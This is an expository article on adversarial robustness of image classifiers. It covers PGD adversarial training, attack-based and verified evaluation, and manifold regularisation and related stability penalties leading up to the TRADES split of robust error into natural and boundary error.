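# Manifold regularisation and TRADES: training neural networks for stability separately from accuracy

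## Adversarial examples, accuracy and stability

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. The system is usually an image classifier, which can label a photograph of a frog "frog" but label a copy that people can't distinguish from it "truck". Researchers described the problem for neural networks in 2013 and have looked for training methods that prevent it ever since. A network withstands such changes when its answer is right and stays the same under every small change. Accuracy and stability are different properties, so one can try to train for each separately. TRADES, a training method from 2019, has one term in its loss for accuracy and another for stability. Manifold regularisation, an idea from 2006, offers another way to train for stability by penalising a learned function for varying too much over realistic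 data.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane and frog, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

### Scores, probabilities and losses

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an input $x$ into $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ (also known as logits), and its answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

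$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training also needs a measure of how bad this output is when the right class is $y$, and the standard choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$. Here it is 0.41 if the first class is right and 2.41 if the third is.

Cross-entropy compares an output with a label. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two outputs $P$ and $Q$ with each other:

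$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a small change to the image swaps the top two scores, from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0). The divergence between the two resulting distributions is 0.42, and computing it does not require the label. $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ equals the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$ minus the entropy of $P$, which does not depend on $Q$. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use this to show that if $P$ is fixed, both losses push $Q$ in the same direction. In a stability term, though, $P$ usually comes from the network being trained, so it can change too.

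### What counts as a small change

For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if its distance from $x$ is at most some limit $\epsilon$ and the network gives it a class other than $y$. Whether $x'$ counts as adversarial therefore depends on the choice of distance measure and $\epsilon$.

The most common distance, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, is the largest change to any single number in the image. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the usual limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps. The Euclidean or $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted both limits for a public leaderboard, on the grounds that changes this small should not change the true label. The two limits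 allow different changes, since moving all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, far over 0.5. The Euclidean limit would instead let one number move by 0.5 if the others stayed fixed.

Ordinary networks are not robust to attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255. One on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% under such attacks.

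Real attackers have no reason to respect this kind of limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the setting is highly limited, but defend robustness to these small changes as a necessary condition. They argue that a network that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic changes too, although withstanding the small changes doesn't guarantee that it will withstand the realistic ones.

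### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small on the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst allowed change inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images.

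For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the limit and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each of the 3,072 numbers whether raising or lowering it makes the loss larger. Then it moves every number by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, pulls anything that has strayed outside the limit back to the edge, and repeats:

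$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon \left( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign} \, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \right)$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls the result of each step back within the limit $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 each and a limit of 8/255. Each weight update then needs seven extra gradient computations, which makes adversarial training slow.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum of the loss, which has many separate peaks, so the case for using it is empirical. When Madry et al. restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better. Their adversarially trained wide network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.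 Its accuracy under attack depended on the attack's strength, falling from 56.1% against a one-step attack to 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

### Robust means right and stable

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (Jin and Rinard, 2020) defines stability without reference to the label: a classifier $f$ is stable at $x$ if $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ that an allowed change to $x$ can produce.

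They also state how the three fit together. A classifier is robust at an input exactly when it is stable there and classifies the input correctly. The proof takes two lines. If the classifier is robust at $x$, then every allowed version of $x$ gets the right label, including $x$ itself (no change is an allowed change), so the answer is both right and constant. And if the answer at $x$ is right and never changes nearby, it is right everywhere nearby. Four inputs cover the possible cases:

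| Input | Right as it stands? | Same answer under every allowed change? | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| D | no | no | no |

On these four inputs, clean accuracy is 50%, stability is 50% and robust accuracy is 25%. The TRADES analysis calls input B a boundary error. Input D counts as a robust error because the unaltered image is already misclassified, even though some allowed change might correct it.

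A stable classifier isn't necessarily accurate. One that labels every image "frog" is perfectly stable, and the KL divergence between its outputs at any two images can be zero. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test set, its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy are both 10%. Training can produce such a classifier even without a separate stability term. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some converged to always predicting one class, although the same networks could learn an accurate classifier from ordinary data.

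Jin and Rinard hypothesise that training for stability and accuracy separately will produce robustness as a by-product. The equivalence makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because the equivalence holds for each input, while training works on averages. A network with 90% clean accuracy that is stable on 60% of inputs could have a robust accuracy between 50% and 60%, depending on how many of the misclassified inputs are also unstable. The range is wider for weaker networks. The 50% accuracy and 50% stability in the table would be compatible with any robust accuracy from 0% to 50%.

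### Measuring robustness by attack

Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard (no known method is efficient in every case), so in practice people attack the network and measure the share of inputs it still classifies correctly. An attack that finds a misclassified input within the limit proves that the network is not robust there, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The measured share is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

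In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the network and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue for white-box tests by default, since a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret.

White-box attacks such as PGD follow gradients, so a network with uninformative gradients will look robust to them even if it isn't. This is called gradient masking, and it can arise by accident. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the probability of the right class approaches one, and eventually the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can therefore make PGD ineffective without changing any of the network's answers. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness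 with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that PGD was ineffective against a published CIFAR-10 network until they divided its scores by a constant.

Masking was common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of those completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs:

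- a one-step attack does better than a many-step one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradients find none;
- raising the limit does not raise the attack's success rate, or an attack with no limit at all still fails on some inputs.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, so that poor tuning can't weaken the test. The attacks run one after another, each only on the inputs where all the earlier attacks failed.

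- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls. It removes the risk of a badly chosen step.
- Auto-PGD with a "difference of logits ratio" loss works on the gap between the right class's score and a rival's, divided by the spread of the top scores. Rescaling the scores has no effect on this loss. The attack tries nine rival classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, where PGD looks for the largest loss within the limit.
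- Square Attack is a black-box random search that uses the scores and no gradients, so it can succeed where masking defeats the other three.

The AutoAttack results show why one attack is not enough. A CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under Auto-PGD with the ratio loss. On another network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Across 49 non-randomised networks from published defences, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

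AutoAttack is still the accepted test. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, used its results for 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks at the 8/255 limit, which average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. But AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and sometimes a loose one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences with attacks built for each one, found that no single strategy would have broken them all, and concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. MeanSparse, a modification to an already trained network, would rank first on the leaderboard with its 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowers this to 73.10%, just below the 73.71% of the network now in first place.

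### Proving robustness

A verifier tries to prove that no allowed change to a given input alters the network's answer. Verified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an input without a proof may still be robust.

The simplest technique is interval bound propagation. It replaces each number in the image with the range of values it could take, from $x - \epsilon$ to $x + \epsilon$, and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the right class still exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change can cause an error. The ranges grow at every layer and soon include combinations that no real input produces, so the method often fails to prove that an image is safe from such errors even when it is. Complete verifiers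 avoid this problem by splitting the task into cases until they have an exact answer, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that this annual contest capped running time at six hours per benchmark, or 3.6 minutes for each of 100 inputs. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for running out of time, and it lost 150 for a wrong answer.

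When the two bounds meet, the true value is known exactly. They nearly do for a small CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench, which has a verified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.64%. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The leaderboard's first entry has 93.68% clean accuracy but no verified accuracy, and Melis and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks are generally hard to verify. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a proof covers only the inputs it was run on, so it gives no guarantee for new ones.

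### The manifold assumption

All these definitions concern what a network does near natural images, which are a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and most such lists look like static. The manifold assumption is that natural inputs lie on or near a smooth surface (the data manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Jin and Rinard roughly estimate that, even if each image accounted for a ball of radius 0.25, covering the whole space would take at least $2^{3072}$ images, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images could not cover 16 dimensions. If the manifold assumption holds, a network only needs to be stable on the surface and in a thin layer around it, thick enough to contain the allowed changes. Nobody has a description of the surface, so any penalty on how much a function varies over it has to be computed from the sample of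 images.

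## 2006 to 2018: penalising changes in a network's output

In *Manifold Regularization*, Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006) showed how to compute such a penalty from samples. They wanted to learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, which is called semi-supervised learning, and did not consider adversarial examples. Given only one positive and one negative point in a plane, the natural classifier is a straight line between them. If many unlabelled points then show that the data have a curved shape, a circular boundary may make more sense. They assumed that two inputs close together along the data manifold have similar label probabilities, so a good function changes slowly along the manifold.

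### The manifold regulariser

Their method chooses the function $f$ that minimises a sum of three parts:

$$\frac{1}{l} \sum_{i=1}^{l} V(x_i, y_i, f) \; + \; \gamma_A \|f\|_K^2 \; + \; \gamma_I \|f\|_I^2$$

Here $l$ is the number of labelled examples, and $V$ is a loss, such as squared error, that measures how well $f$ fits their labels. The ambient penalty $\|f\|_K^2$ keeps $f$ simple over the whole input space, including regions where no data fall. Its exact form depends on a kernel $K$, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The intrinsic penalty $\|f\|_I^2$ limits how much $f$ varies over the data manifold $\mathcal{M}$, and a natural choice for it is

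$$\|f\|_I^2 = \int_{\mathcal{M}} \|\nabla_{\mathcal{M}} f(x)\|^2 \, dP(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathcal{M}} f$ is the slope of $f$ along the surface. The integral averages the square of that slope over the distribution $P$ of the data, so a steep slope adds most to the penalty where data are common.

Belkin and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the ambient penalty as well. The learner has only sampled points from the manifold, so the problem is ill-posed if nothing else constrains $f$. The manifold assumption might also be wrong for the data.

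Since the manifold is unknown, they estimate the integral from pairs of samples:

$$\|f\|_I^2 \approx \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i) - f(x_j)\big)^2 \, W_{ij}, \qquad W_{ij} = e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / s}$$

The sum runs over all $n$ inputs, labelled or not, and uses no labels. The weight $W_{ij}$ is a Gaussian kernel, which is close to 1 for near neighbours and falls quickly towards 0 with distance, at a rate that $s$ controls.

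For example, if three points lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3, and $s = 1$, the weights are 0.368 for the pair at distance 1, 0.018 for the pair at distance 2 and 0.0001 for the pair at distance 3. A function with values (0, 0, 1) at these points changes across the wide gap, and one with values (0, 1, 1) changes across the narrow gap. Counting each pair once, the weighted squared differences add up to 0.018 for the first function and 0.368 for the second. The double sum counts each pair twice, so doubling these totals and dividing by $n^2 = 9$ gives penalties of about 0.004 and 0.082, which makes the penalty about twenty times as large for the function that changes between the closer points.

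The graph Laplacian packs the same calculation into a matrix. It is $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the row sums of $W$. For the three points,

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.368 & -0.368 & 0.000 \\ -0.368 & 0.386 & -0.018 \\ 0.000 & -0.018 & 0.018 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of function values, $\mathbf{f}^T L \mathbf{f}$ is the sum with each pair counted once, which is 0.368 for the values (0, 1, 1). The double sum counts each pair twice, so it equals $2\,\mathbf{f}^T L \mathbf{f}$. Belkin and colleagues drop the factor of 2, which makes no practical difference because doubling $\gamma_I$ compensates for it.

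Under certain conditions, the estimated penalty converges to the true one as the sample grows. The gain can be large when the method suits the problem. In *Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning*, Niyogi (2013) described a class of problems that no learner can learn effectively from labelled data alone, but for which a learner needs relatively few labels if it learns the manifold from unlabelled data.

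But the estimate needs dense samples. If the three points are spread to positions 0, 3 and 9, the largest weight falls to 0.0001, and the penalty is close to zero whatever the function does. Multiplying $s$ by nine restores the old weights, but the penalty now compares points at least three units apart, so a function could jump up and down between them without increasing the penalty. Image data are similarly sparse. Jin and Rinard conclude that on CIFAR-10 the original regulariser gives almost no information unless one adds new points close to each image.

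The integral is an average over the whole manifold, so even with more data it can be small when the function changes sharply in a few places. Stability depends on the worst change in output near each input, including at points slightly off the manifold, where the intrinsic penalty doesn't apply.

### Making the neighbours artificially

If a dataset contains no close neighbours, one can manufacture them by altering each image slightly and penalising the difference between the network's outputs on the two versions. Lee, Choi and Yoon (2015), in *Manifold Regularized Deep Neural Networks using Adversarial Examples*, did this for explicitly manifold-based reasons. Earlier attempts to combine manifold learning with deep networks had used neighbours from the training set, and in high dimensions even the nearest training images have little in common. Lee and colleagues instead moved each image a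 fixed distance $\beta$ up the gradient of the classification loss $L$:

$$x' = x + \beta \, \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta; x, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta; x, y)\|}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|a(x_i) - a(x_i')\|^2$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer, from which it computes the scores. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of $\Phi$. A single-step search finds the perturbation. The search uses the label to choose the direction, but $\Phi$ itself compares only the two versions of the image. The penalty starts after some ordinary training, because an untrained network has no meaningful adversarial direction.

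On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 89.10% to 89.84% for a network that already used dropout (randomly switching off units during training). One-step adversarial training also reached 89.84%. Lee and colleagues showed that the penalty brought the hidden layers' responses to $x$ and $x'$ closer together, but they reported no accuracy under attack, so their results provide little evidence about robustness.

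### Random noise

A cheaper way to make a neighbour is to add noise. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, were worried about everyday image processing. A compressed or slightly cropped copy of a photograph looks the same to a person but can produce a very different output. Their method, stability training, draws a noisy copy of each image at every step and minimises

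$$L_0(x) \; - \; \alpha \sum_{j} P(j \mid x) \log P(j \mid x'), \qquad x' = x + \eta, \quad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $L_0$ is the usual loss against the label, $P(j \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$, and $\eta$ is independent Gaussian noise on each pixel. The paper describes the second term as a KL divergence, but as written it is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, so making it small also pushes the network towards confident answers on the clean image.

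Zheng and colleagues applied the label loss only to the clean image because the network underfitted when they trained on noisy copies as if they were ordinary examples. Its score on an image-ranking task fell from 7,312 to 6,300 with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, and to 5,065 with $\sigma = 0.2$. Using the noisy copies only in the stability term avoided the problem. TRADES later did the same, applying the label term to clean images and the stability term to pairs of clean and perturbed images.

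Zheng and colleagues tested stability training on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy barely changed (77.8% before, 77.9% after), while accuracy on heavily compressed JPEG copies rose from 61.1% to 67.9%. The noise used in training didn't resemble JPEG artefacts, so the benefit extended to a kind of distortion the network had not been trained on. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, later found the same on ImageNet for a broader range of distortions, and that the method was less sensitive to its settings than training on distorted images. But Zheng and colleagues did not test their networks against attacks that search for a harmful change.

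### Searching without the label

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) replaces the random direction with the most damaging one. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced it, and the fuller account is Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. The perturbation is the change of limited Euclidean length that moves the network's output furthest from where it is now:

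$$r^* = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \hat\theta) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x + r, \hat\theta)\big)$$

Training then minimises the label loss on the labelled images plus $\alpha$ times the average of $\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \hat\theta) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x + r^*, \theta)\big)$ over all images. The hat on $\hat\theta$ marks the current weights, which the update treats as constants, so the penalty's gradient passes only through the output on the altered image. The network's current output serves as a "virtual" label, so neither the search for $r^*$ nor the penalty needs a real one, and unlabelled images are as useful for this term as labelled ones.

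The search has an awkward start. At $r = 0$ the two outputs are equal and the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction to follow. Miyato and colleagues therefore use the curvature. For small $r$,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \, r^T H r$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to $r$. The worst direction is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue, meaning the direction that $H$ stretches most. For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has 3,072 rows and columns, and computing its eigenvectors for every image at every step would take far too long. A procedure called power iteration avoids this:

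1. Pick a random direction $d$ of length one.
2. Move the image a tiny distance along $d$ (they used $10^{-6}$) and compute the gradient of the divergence there. This gradient is proportional to $Hd$.
3. Rescale the result to length one and use it as the new $d$. Repeat if necessary.

Each multiplication by $H$ turns $d$ towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and $d$ starts with equal parts of both eigenvectors, one round leaves them in the ratio 100 to 1. One round was enough in practice. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, test error was 14.18% with one round and 14.25% with four. A training step takes no more than about three times as much computation as an ordinary one.

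To measure how much the search helped, Miyato and colleagues also ran the method with no power iterations, which leaves the perturbation random. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, test error on clean images was 6.67% without either penalty, 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with searched ones. With only 4,000 labels the gap was wider, at 18.56% for random and 14.87% for searched. Random perturbations also make the updates noisier, which might have explained the difference, so they averaged nine per update on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tuned the penalty's weight. Random perturbations still did worse. They attribute this to the random version penalising the sum of the eigenvalues of $H$, whereas VAT penalises the largest one.

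Nearly all of these results measure clean accuracy, which VAT aimed to improve. The perturbation size that worked best on CIFAR-10 left images "on the verge of total corruption", a far larger change than is usually called adversarial. Networks trained with VAT made far fewer errors on perturbed images than networks trained without it. But VAT's own search generated those perturbations, and a stronger attack might have found more errors.

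### Penalising the gradient itself

Another option is to drop the altered copy and penalise the slope directly. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived a method from 1992 known as double backpropagation. With $H(y, \hat{y})$ now standing for the cross-entropy between the label and the network's output, it minimises

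$$H(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda \, \|\nabla_x H(y, \hat{y})\|_2^2$$

The method uses the gradient, which describes the effect of infinitely small changes in every direction, so it needs no random or searched perturbation. It is closely related to adding noise, because for a smooth function and small Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, the expected squared change in the function is about $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of its gradient. It also resembles the integral of Belkin and colleagues, except that the gradient covers all directions in the input space and is taken of the loss, which depends on the label. Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried replacing the label with equal probabilities for all classes, but the version that used the label gave the best robustness.

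They tested their networks on MNIST and two other sets of small images of digits and letters, mostly with one-step attacks. The networks withstood transferred adversarial examples, which an attacker computes on one network and uses against another, and often did better than adversarially trained networks when the perturbations were large. However, Ross and Doshi-Velez remark that the networks seem vulnerable to white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients. Resisting white-box attacks but not transferred examples would be a sign of gradient masking. These networks showed the reverse pattern, but their apparent robustness still depended on the attacker not using their gradients.

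### Adversarial logit pairing

By 2018, PGD had become the standard attack, and Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, built a stability penalty on top of it. They argued that adversarial training teaches a network to give an image $x$ and its attacked version $\tilde{x}$ the same label, but nothing tells it that $\tilde{x}$ is more like $x$ than like any other image of that class. So they added a term that pulls the two sets of scores (logits) together:

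$$J(\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \|z(x_i) - z(\tilde{x}_i)\|^2$$

Several steps of PGD generate the perturbation. $J$ is the adversarial training loss on a mixture of clean and attacked images, so the loss on attacked images still depends on their labels, and the method only partly separates accuracy from stability.

On ImageNet with a limit of 16/255, the reported accuracy under white-box attack rose from 3.9% with adversarial training alone to 27.9% with logit pairing. The attacks were targeted, meaning they were designed to make the network choose one particular wrong class, and they used at most ten steps.

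The results of two side experiments in the same paper look suspicious in hindsight. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give similar scores to two random unaltered images, usually of different classes, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. Neither method compares an image with a perturbed copy of itself, yet both seemed to give substantial robustness on small datasets. Kannan and colleagues were surprised, and recommended clean pairing as a defence that requires little computation.

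Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Targeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and 98.6% of them produced the class the attacker wanted. Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The attack was standard PGD with more steps. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code reduced accuracy significantly, and Engstrom and colleagues then ran their own version for up to 1,000 steps. Their plots showed that the loss surface around test images was bumpier than an undefended network's. This bumpiness slowed the attack but did not stop it.

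Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The released network had also learned from clean labels only, as Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, pointed out, whereas the original paper mainly recommended the mixture. Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained a range of networks themselves and attacked each with many combinations of step size, step count and random restarts. These are their CIFAR-10 results, on 1,000 test images with a limit of 16/255, twice the usual one:

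| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps, 1 start | PGD, 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, labels on clean images only | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

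Logit squeezing looks like the best defence in the table under the weak attack. But its accuracy on MNIST fell from 70.6% to 39.0% when the attack took more and larger steps, and to 5.0% when the attack also used 10,000 restarts.

Adversarial logit pairing did better than its reputation suggests. On CIFAR-10, the version that uses labels only on clean images, and so fully separates accuracy from stability, had higher robust and clean accuracy than adversarial training. Results were worse on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A network trained with the same separation but with targeted attacks fell to 0.8% robust accuracy, and adding the pairing term to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy only from 16.3% to 16.5% while lowering clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues also warn that some of the remaining gain might come from a distorted loss surface. Still,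 the CIFAR-10 result suggests that the claims for logit pairing failed mainly because the attacks used in training and testing were weak, and that a stability term with a properly searched perturbation was worth pursuing.

### The older penalties against PGD

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) were the first to test stability training and the gradient penalty against a strong white-box attack on a common benchmark. They trained the same wide network with each method on CIFAR-10 and attacked it using 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. Stability training gave 94.64% clean accuracy and 0.15% robust accuracy, while the gradient penalty gave 95.34% and 0%.

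After stability training, a network can be very steady under random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, where every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each number moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.017. If an attacker matches each move to the sign of its weight, the score changes by 0.96, which is 55 times as much. This factor is the square root of 3,072, so it grows with the size of the image. The main problem is that stability training averages over directions, while an attacker needs only one. Averaging over images matters less, because robust accuracy is also an average over images.

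The gradient penalty doesn't have this flaw, since penalising the length of the gradient limits the slope in the steepest direction. But it measures the slope only at the training image, and the loss may rise much faster a short distance away. A network can also shrink the gradient of cross-entropy by becoming more confident, without moving its decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues did not test which of these explains the 0%.

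They also didn't report how heavily they weighted either penalty. Their ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 95.29%, almost the same as with the gradient penalty, so the penalties may have been too weak to change much. Heavier ones might have added some robustness while lowering clean accuracy. The retest is good evidence that these penalties don't give robustness without lowering clean accuracy, and weaker evidence that they can't give it at any setting.

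A further result from the same experiments suggests that the missing element was a multi-step search for perturbations. Zhang and colleagues also tested an older regulariser that compares the network's output on attacked images with the correct label. When trained with one-step perturbations, the network could not withstand multi-step PGD. With a ten-step search, it reached 45.89% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 85.25%, about ten points below that of ordinary training.

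## January 2019: TRADES splits robust error in two

In January 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave the stability term a mathematical basis, which the earlier penalties had lacked. They started from an exact equation for robust error and bounded its parts with losses that gradient descent can minimise.

The theory covers classification with two classes. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the network outputs a single score $f(X)$, and its answer is the sign of that score. The product $f(X)Y$ is therefore positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. A score of zero counts as an error.

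### Natural error plus boundary error

Three probabilities describe how a classifier does on an input $X$ drawn from the data:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) = \Pr\big[f(X)Y \le 0\big]$$

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \Pr\big[f(X')Y \le 0 \text{ for some } X' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } X\big]$$

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f) = \Pr\big[f(X)Y > 0, \text{ and } f(X')f(X) \le 0 \text{ for some } X' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } X\big]$$

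These are the natural error, the robust error and the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues' starting point is that

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

This holds because the two sides agree for every input, and therefore on average for any data, any classifier and any perturbation limit. If the network gets an input wrong without perturbation, the input counts as a natural error and a robust error, but not as a boundary error. If the network gets it right, $f(X)$ and $Y$ have the same sign, so $f(X')Y \le 0$ exactly when $f(X')f(X) \le 0$, and the input is a robust error exactly when it is a boundary error. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) instead defines boundary risk as the robust error minus the natural error.

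The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so its natural error is 12.70% and its boundary error is at least 40.26%. About three quarters of its known robust error therefore comes from images that it classifies correctly until someone alters them.

Zhang and colleagues say their analysis formally justifies the existence of adversarial examples, since networks are vulnerable when many inputs lie near the decision boundary (the set of points where the score is zero). This is closer to a restatement than an explanation, because boundary error is defined as the share of inputs that are correctly classified but lie near the boundary. The equation doesn't explain why so many inputs lie there.

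### A distribution where the two errors conflict

Minimising natural error can make boundary error as large as possible. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true label alternates between negative and positive on intervals of width $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 0.1$, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, inputs from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

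The best ordinary classifier follows the labels exactly and makes no natural errors. But every input is within 0.1 of an interval with the other label. An attacker can move 0.37, which is positive, to 0.27 or 0.47, both of which the classifier labels negative. A classifier that labels every input positive is wrong on half of them, but no attack can change its output.

| | Best ordinary classifier | Always positive |
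|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

No classifier has a robust error below 1/2 on this distribution, so the useless one is optimal by that measure.

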